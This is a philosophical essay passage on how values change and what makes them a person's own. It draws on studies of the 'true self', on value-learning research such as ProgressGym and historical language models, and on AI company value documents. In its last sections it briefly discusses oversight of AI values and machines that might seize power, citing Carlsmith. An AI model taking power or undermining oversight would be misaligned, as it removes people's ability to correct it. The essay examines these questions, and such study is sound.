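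The test of fit is easy to manipulate. A surgeon who knew that Ben was loyal could choose a new value to match. The result also depends on how broadly we describe the old values. Anne's love fits well with "caring for those who depend on her" but badly with "keeping her weekends free". Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians before he became the apostle Paul, seems to fail the test completely, but he seems to pass if we describe what he valued as wholehearted service to God.

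Of the three, though, only fit measures continuity. The other two concern whether a value is a person's own, which it can be even if it is entirely new to them. If Anne had never cared for anyone before the baby, her love for it could still be her own, but she would not have been a loving person all along.

### What people think makes someone the same

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American adults on which changes make people say that someone is no longer the same person. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car crash. Each participant read one of five outcomes and rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as the neutral point. The average was 2.3 when his mind had not changed, 2.7 when he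 could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost his memories, 3.7 when he had lost all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. Participants on average therefore leaned only slightly towards saying that the man without a conscience was not Jim.

In another experiment, 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much each of 56 changes would alter the friend's true self. The table shows the average ratings, from 0% (no change) to 100% (complete change).

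| Type of trait | Pill | Old friend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral traits | 61 | 62 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 |
| Memory | 39 | 36 |
| Perception | 38 | 30 |

In the other two experiments, participants judged which traits would follow a soul into a new body (318 people) or survive reincarnation (118 people). Moral traits came first again, and believing in souls made no difference. When participants had to choose which of two traits would survive, they picked honesty in 89% of the pairs that included it, and messiness in 6%.

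Strohminger and Nichols suggest that morality matters so much because we keep track of people as possible friends and partners. Participants thought a pill would change someone by 69% if it stopped him from recognising his loved ones, but by only 19% if it stopped him from recognising celebrities. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful. However, *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people with more psychopathic traits gave morality less extra weight or none.

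It is unclear how these participants would judge Anne's case. Coming to love a child seems more important than a preference such as wanting to be a doctor, which scored only 36% in the pill study, but it isn't quite like becoming honest either.

### Approval and the true self

In experiments published in 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe told participants about people whose behaviour had become morally better or worse. Participants were more likely to say that the person's true self had emerged when the change was for the better. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) summarise the findings as showing that adults see another person's true self as morally good.

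What counted as better depended on who was judging. In a second study, liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes revealed a person's true self, and each group tended to pick the changes it approved of. A third study described a man whose beliefs about homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. Participants judged his true self by their own values, whether those matched his beliefs or his feelings. This is a problem for the view that Frankfurt's test captures common sense, because the man's considered view of his desires did not decide what participants took to be truly his.

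A 2018 study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Even Americans with a low opinion of human nature thought people were good deep down.

In 2017, De Freitas, Kevin Tobia, Newman and Knobe extended the idea to nations and other entities. When an imaginary nation became more egalitarian, participants were more likely to say it was still the same nation than when it became more discriminatory. The size of this difference depended on the participants' own values. The researchers traced the difference to a belief that things are essentially good. Changing what participants believed about a thing's essence also changed their judgements about whether it was still the same thing.

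These results suggest that when people recognise a new value as their own, or as their country's, they may partly be expressing approval of it. This would explain why most Americans now see abolition as what their country always stood for. It is also a reason for caution about Moody-Adams's claim that moral progress deepens people's grasp of concepts they already have. But biased judgements about continuity can still be true. Jefferson's draft calls enslaved Africans "men", which is evidence about what he meant whether or not the reader approves of abolition.

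Approval also explains only part of this. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral improvement and moral decline both disrupt identity more than memory loss does. The ratings of the old friend show the same pattern. Seven changes for the worse, such as becoming racist or cruel, averaged about 65%, while six for the better, such as becoming generous or humble, averaged about 59%. The two lists aren't equally extreme, but even the improvements scored far above changes in taste, which averaged 31%. People may think that a man who becomes generous has both changed a great deal and become who he really was.

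Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging brief descriptions of strangers. Strohminger and Nichols point out that memories and desires may matter more when people think about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research in which people saw negative and unwanted changes as more drastic, apparently because they expect their future selves to improve. Approval therefore probably somewhat influences how people see their own lives too. But these experiments didn't ask anyone whether a value they had acquired was their own, or compare a case like Anne's with one like Ben's.

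Anne's approval of her new life is therefore weak evidence that she was always a loving person underneath. Her childless friends may be able to give better evidence, particularly any who think motherhood has made her dull. If even they remember how lovingly she looked after the dog, that is good evidence that she was loving before she became a mother.

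## Machines that learn values from people and from the past

Anne's friends could judge whether she had always been loving because they had known her for years. In what researchers call value learning, a machine tries to work out what people value, usually from only a record of what they did, said or wrote. This raises the same difficulty that Rachels and Brandt faced, since people can do the same thing for different reasons. If people's values change, the machine must also decide which changes to follow.

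### Two explanations for one record

Suppose Jun's mother asks him for 2,000 yuan every month, and he sends exactly that for two years. A machine analyzing his bank records compares two explanations. Jun may value his mother's comfort, which rises with each extra 1,000 yuan, but by less each time. Or he may value obeying her, which is worth 8 points to him if he sends exactly what she asks and nothing otherwise. In both cases, each 1,000 yuan he gives up subtracts 2 points.

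| Amount sent | He values her comfort | He values obedience, and she asks for 2,000 | He values obedience, and she tells him to send nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| 1,000 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| 2,000 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| 3,000 | 11 − 6 = 5 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 − 6 = −6 |

Sending 2,000 is the best choice under either explanation, so another 20 years of the same payments would not help the machine choose between them. Then Jun gets engaged, and his mother tells him to send nothing and save for the wedding, although she needs the money as much as before. He will keep sending 2,000 if he values her comfort, but will stop if he values obedience.

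Jun's response doesn't settle the matter, because he may not always act on his values. People are forgetful, proud and easily pressured. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function *R*, which gives how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. (Armstrong is the mathematician who argued with Wei Dai about slaveholders.) The machine observes only the behaviour, π, and looks for a planner and reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π.

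Their first theorem is that any behaviour can fit any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person values. So if Jun stops sending money, the machine can still infer that he values his mother's comfort and gave in to her against his better judgement.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Jun's table shows why. If every total in the comfort column is made negative, so that he now values his mother's discomfort, the totals become 0, −4, −6 and −5. If his planner also always picks the option he values least, he still sends 2,000. In general, if *p* and *R* fit a person's behaviour, so do −*p* and −*R*, because the two reversals cancel out. The program for the reversed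 pair is only slightly longer than the original, so simplicity can't distinguish a son who values his mother's comfort from one who values her discomfort but always chooses what he values least.

Simplicity may even favour absurd explanations. Saying that Jun values nothing and just behaves as he does takes very little code beyond a description of his behaviour. A realistic account would have to specify how forgetful he is and how much his mother's disapproval affects him, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would be longer. Their formal results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Still, a preference for short programs probably could not, on its own, rule out the explanation that Jun is a hateful son.

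People rule him out easily. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this is because they share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A machine would need such assumptions too, and it matters whose assumptions it gets. The paper cites a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. One observer might assume that a grown man who pays when asked is controlled by his mother, and another that he is devoted to her. The machine could ask Jun, but it would then have to assume that he understands his own motives and is honest about them.

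### Nine centuries of text

A language model learns by predicting text, so it can pick up such assumptions from what people have written. Its assumptions therefore depend partly on when the text was written. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that systems trained on today's opinions would reinforce those opinions in millions of users and so entrench today's moral mistakes, a danger they call value lock-in. As a remedy, they proposed training AI systems to learn how moral views change, and built a collection of texts, models and tests to support this.

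The collection contains 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all of it in English. For each of the nine centuries, the researchers trained separate copies of Meta's Llama 3 model, in two sizes, on that century's texts. They used the resulting 18 models to stand in for the people of those centuries, asked them thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and reduced each model's answers to a profile of 19 numbers.

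They set three tasks for an AI system that learns from these stand-ins:

- In PG-Follow, the system sees the preferences of each century in turn and has to match them.
- In PG-Predict, it gets the same information, but its score gives extra weight to resembling later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, it also influences the people it learns from. At each step, the researchers train the simulated humans on the next century's answers and then on the AI system's answers. They then check how closely the simulated humans resemble those of real history, again giving later centuries more weight.

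The simplest methods update the system to match the current century. Others extend past changes into the future, along a straight line or a curve. The table shows the best score for each approach.

| Task | Full score | Match the current century | Extend a straight line | Extend a curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | 45 | 38.6 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

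Forecasting did not improve the best score even on the prediction task. One reason may be that the forecasts are crude. Suppose one century's model prefers answer A, recorded as −1, and the next century's model prefers answer B, recorded as +1. A straight-line forecast for the century after that is +3, an even stronger preference for B, which is a bad forecast if opinion changed once and then stayed the same. The results also depended heavily on the training method, and some combinations damaged the system so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

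The high scores on the first task are less impressive than they look. The score for each century is the cosine similarity between two profiles, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. Suppose there were only two values, and a century's profile had 0.8 for loyalty and 0.6 for fairness, while the AI system's had 0.6 for loyalty and 0.8 for fairness. Their similarity would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If this happened in all eight centuries, the system would rank the two values in the wrong order every time and still score about 7.7 out of 8, which is higher than any method achieved. The real profiles have 19 numbers, but these are also built from probabilities, so they are never negative, which pushes similarities up. The published results also don't include a comparison with a system that never updates.

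It is also unclear how much ProgressGym measures changing values rather than changing language. The researchers used a modern language model to clean the old texts and told it to translate older English into modern English. This makes differences between centuries less likely to come from words like "thou", but it may also remove moral differences, since such a translator would probably turn Homer's *agathos* into "good". Every century's model also started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. When the researchers asked the larger thirteenth-century model about God and the king, its answer included "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A thirteenth-century bishop would be unlikely to describe his own king's authority as a belief held in many monarchies.

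The models' worldviews generally became less alike the further apart their centuries were, as one would expect if training had captured some real change. But their answers about basic moral concerns, such as harm and fairness, hardly differed across nine centuries. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the old texts may instead have done little to change what Llama 3 had already learned. The researchers write that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The mixture of sources also changes over time, so a century with more sermons in its archive will look more religious whatever people believed. ProgressGym therefore mostly measures how much a modern model's answers change when it is trained on modernised old texts.

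Two of the three scores used by Qiu and colleagues reward resemblance to later centuries, whatever those centuries valued, so they build in the problem of hindsight that Moody-Adams faced over abolition. Qiu and colleagues nonetheless describe their approach as neutral about values because it assumes no direction of progress in advance.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Several groups have since tried to avoid contamination by training models from scratch on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller model, TypewriterLM, trained on texts from 1700 to 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a Classical Chinese model intended for research on historical language and on how well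 models keep to a cutoff date.

Modern text is hard to keep out of the training data, because old books have modern introductions and scanned copies carry library stamps. Some information about the Second World War and the United Nations reached talkie despite filtering. Ready-made examples for teaching a model to hold a conversation also contain modern ideas of how an assistant should behave. Levine and colleagues instead took examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but they used a current Claude model to judge the answers, and after this training an early version of talkie answered in bulleted lists.

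Luo and colleagues argue that modern assumptions survive in the choice of words even after modern facts are removed. They therefore built TypewriterLM's example answers from passages written before 1913, using only words in the passage plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This guards against modern assumptions better than ProgressGym's translations do, although a modern Claude model still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

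In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people talk to such a model. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to use either talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. Participants predicted how their model would complete sentences about moral questions, including the reasons it would give. Before and after, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.5 to 4.7 among those who used talkie, and by less than 0.2 among those who used GPT-5.5.

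The experiment shows that a model can change what people believe about the past, but not that the new belief is more accurate. Participants rated kindness and honesty, but many of their conversations with talkie were about race, women's rights and homosexuality. They also knew talkie was a historical model, which may have influenced how they took its answers. Yakura and colleagues stress that talkie extends what people wrote and libraries preserved, and does not represent what "people in 1930" believed. A servant who never published anything contributes almost nothing to talkie, and contributed nothing to Pollock's diaries.

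The sentences are still a useful way to study continuity, because each one requires a reason as well as a verdict. Talkie answered that spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". A modern parent who never spanks might share that aim and disagree only about whether spanking achieves it. To find out, we could apply Lewis's test and ask the model whether spanking would be right if it made children behave worse. Unlike a diary, the model can answer a new question like that, but its answer would be a guess about how old texts might continue, not something a parent in 1930 actually said.

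Participants also noticed that talkie's answers supported equality in general but included judgements about particular groups that conflicted with it. The American signers and the Turkish survey respondents showed a similar inconsistency. In the model's case, the principle and the prejudice may simply have come from different writers.

### Falling behind, and holding people back

Current models also have trouble with recent change. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer World Values Survey questions on matters such as religion, national pride and whether children should learn obedience. They then compared the estimates with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The models placed most countries close to their latest surveyed position but tended to be several years behind. The models captured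 only part of the actual change, produced change in countries where there had been little, and rarely reproduced a reversal.

To identify reversals, Daryani and colleagues treated each country's survey results as a path on a map and divided the distance between its first and last positions by the total distance it had travelled. A country that moves 3 units in one direction and 2 units back ends up 1 unit from its start after travelling 5, so it scores 0.2. A country that never turns scores 1. Ten countries had clearly moved in one direction, four had hardly moved, seven were candidates for a reversal, and the other 19 were too uncertain to classify. A system that assumes values keep moving in the same direction would therefore be wrong about several countries within 25 years.

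If people rely on such systems, the systems' errors may affect the values they are meant to describe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people and an AI system learn from each other's beliefs about some quantity. The outcome depends on whether (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where *N* is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how far people and the AI system trust each other. In simulations, beliefs moved towards the truth when this product was 0.9, but settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1. The false beliefs arise, roughly speaking, because people get their own opinions back from the AI system and mistake them for new evidence. With 101 agents, trust of only 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

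This model describes beliefs about questions that have a correct answer, and philosophers dispute whether questions about values do. But lock-in would be a loss even if they don't. Villagers who stopped binding their daughters' feet needed to see that other families had stopped. If they had asked a machine whose information was ten years old, they would have heard that everyone still did it.

### Which changes to follow

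If a machine is to follow some changes in people's values but not others, it needs a way to tell which changes people would accept as their own. In the best-known proposal, from 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, suggested that a very powerful machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The machine should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and be cautious where they diverge. For example, if a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated wish is for box B.

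The box example is easy because the man's value stays the same and only a belief changes, as in Lewis's example of the witches. Being "more the people we wished we were" is harder because it changes the person doing the wishing. Alexander Stephens, for example, might have wished to be firmer in his belief in white supremacy. Yudkowsky recognised that an extrapolated wish can be close to us or distant. We would accept a close one as soon as someone explained it, so it has a good claim to be ours. A distant one might bewilder us even after long argument, so we would have to trust the process that produced it.

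The proposal also assumes there is enough agreement to find. Writers on AI alignment distinguish three kinds of value change, and the distinction shows why there may not be. In value replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when a man who thought animals didn't matter comes to think they do and gives up meat. In value development, someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well. In value refinement, someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think it also forbids misleading people with true ones.

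Refinement looks like the best candidate for continuity, but a value can usually be refined in more than one way. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a strong police force keeps violence down. Either adult could say that the child's value had matured. If so, the child had no single extrapolated view for a machine to find, and the result would depend on which experiences and arguments the machine simulated. Whether a change counts as refinement also depends on how broadly we describe the old value, as in the Catholic dispute over interest.

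Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024 that people should judge for themselves whether a change in values is an improvement. In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond in a difficult situation, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. It tries to get past slogans and find out what a person would pay attention to when making the choice. "Family" would not be specific enough, but "noticing when my daughter is afraid to tell me something" might be. This is close to asking for instances of a value. Participants then read about someone who moves from one value to another in that situation and say whether the person has become wiser. The researchers combine the answers into a "moral graph", in which arrows point from each value to those that people judged wiser.

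They tried this with 500 Americans on three divisive questions. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody gave them extra votes.

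The moral graph is more practical than Yudkowsky's proposal because it relies on real people's judgements about small steps, most of which they can understand. But when people judge that someone has become wiser, they may just be expressing approval, as they often are when they judge what someone's true self is. Participants in Savannah in 1861 might have drawn many of their arrows towards Stephens's views. A graph could partly correct for this if people on opposite sides agreed about a step, or if people who had taken it were asked whether they regretted it. It would still record what people thought wise at one time, so someone would have to keep updating it.

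### Values that a company gives a model

AI companies have to choose values for their models before this debate is settled. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic hopes Claude will hold these values as its own. It argues that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and that Claude's actions can still be "a coherent, rational, and endorsed expression of who Claude is". This is close to Frankfurt's test of wholehearted identification.

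Ben passed that test despite his secret surgery, and Claude's training raises the same problem. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, and admits that Claude's agreement with the document isn't strong evidence that the company chose well, because the training helped to produce that agreement. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other ethical values. This makes sense if the training may have gone wrong in ways that neither the company nor Claude can detect. But it means that Claude should accept correction even of values it has come to regard as its own, which few people would accept for themselves.

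In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude's ethics, and the way they develop, to remain recognisable to deep strands of the human ethical tradition. If Claude comes to understand more about ethics than people do, Anthropic wants it to persuade them by legitimate argument. Like Yudkowsky, the company refers to a consensus that might emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways their followers endorsed. It does not say how to tell when such a consensus exists.

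Under the late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, a model should instead pursue only goals that follow from the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. It should not adopt other goals as ends in themselves, such as enforcing morality on its own initiative. A model like this should be easier to redirect when people's values change, but it also has less basis for resisting bad instructions if the people instructing it change for the worse.

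### Drift with or without machines

The American economist Robin Hanson doubts that machines make value change a new problem. He argues that human values have always drifted, and that the drift looks like a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction. The typical distance from the starting point grows without limit, as the square root of the number of steps. If each generation is one step, values will typically be about 10 steps away after 100 generations. Hanson also expects change to speed up. If people care less about others whose values are further from their own, they should therefore expect to dislike the distant future, even if only humans live in it.

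He expects AI systems to take over roles near humans at first, which would force them to have fairly human values. Some systems' values might even drift less than people's, if engineers could store them in a small, protected part of the system. He thinks people who fear drift really want stability in a universe that naturally changes. That might require something like a world government, which he thinks is too difficult and dangerous to attempt now.

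There is little evidence that values follow a random walk. Surveys show some broad trends as well as reversals, and they go back only a few decades. Some values may also be limited in how far they can drift. If Rachels is right that societies die out when they don't care for their young, human societies can't drift very far from valuing that care. But machines don't need parents, so this limit wouldn't apply to them, and Hanson's comparison between human and machine descendants is weakest here.

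Joe Carlsmith, an American philosopher who later helped write Anthropic's constitution, replied to Hanson in a series of essays in 2024. He concedes that if even small differences in values lead to terrible results once someone has enough power, then future humans are a threat too, and so are most people alive today. But he argues that people can fear AI without fearing whatever is different. They can welcome descendants with strange tastes, including artificial ones, and still object to machines that kill them or take power by force. He also thinks the way values change matters, because persuading the next generation with reasons treats them very differently from conditioning them like animals, even if they end up with the same values.

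Hanson assumes that continuity depends on how far values are from ours. If a human great-grandchild and a machine have values equally far from ours, he sees no reason to count one as our heir and the other as a usurper. Carlsmith assumes that continuity also depends on how the values changed, so values very far from ours could still be a legitimate inheritance if each generation had good reasons for its changes and was free to reject them.

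Both assumptions are hard to apply. The distance between two sets of values depends on how we describe them. A future family that leaves an old man's care entirely to a robot has values close to a Confucian family's if we describe the Confucian value as keeping parents safe and fed, but far from them if we describe it as reverence. To use Carlsmith's approach, we need to tell persuasion from conditioning, and the tests of ownership don't sharply separate even Anne from Ben. With his approach, we at least know what evidence to look for, such as whether people heard the arguments against a change and whether those who refused it could go on living as before. Historians can often find this out about past changes, and the people who build and use these machines could record it from now on.
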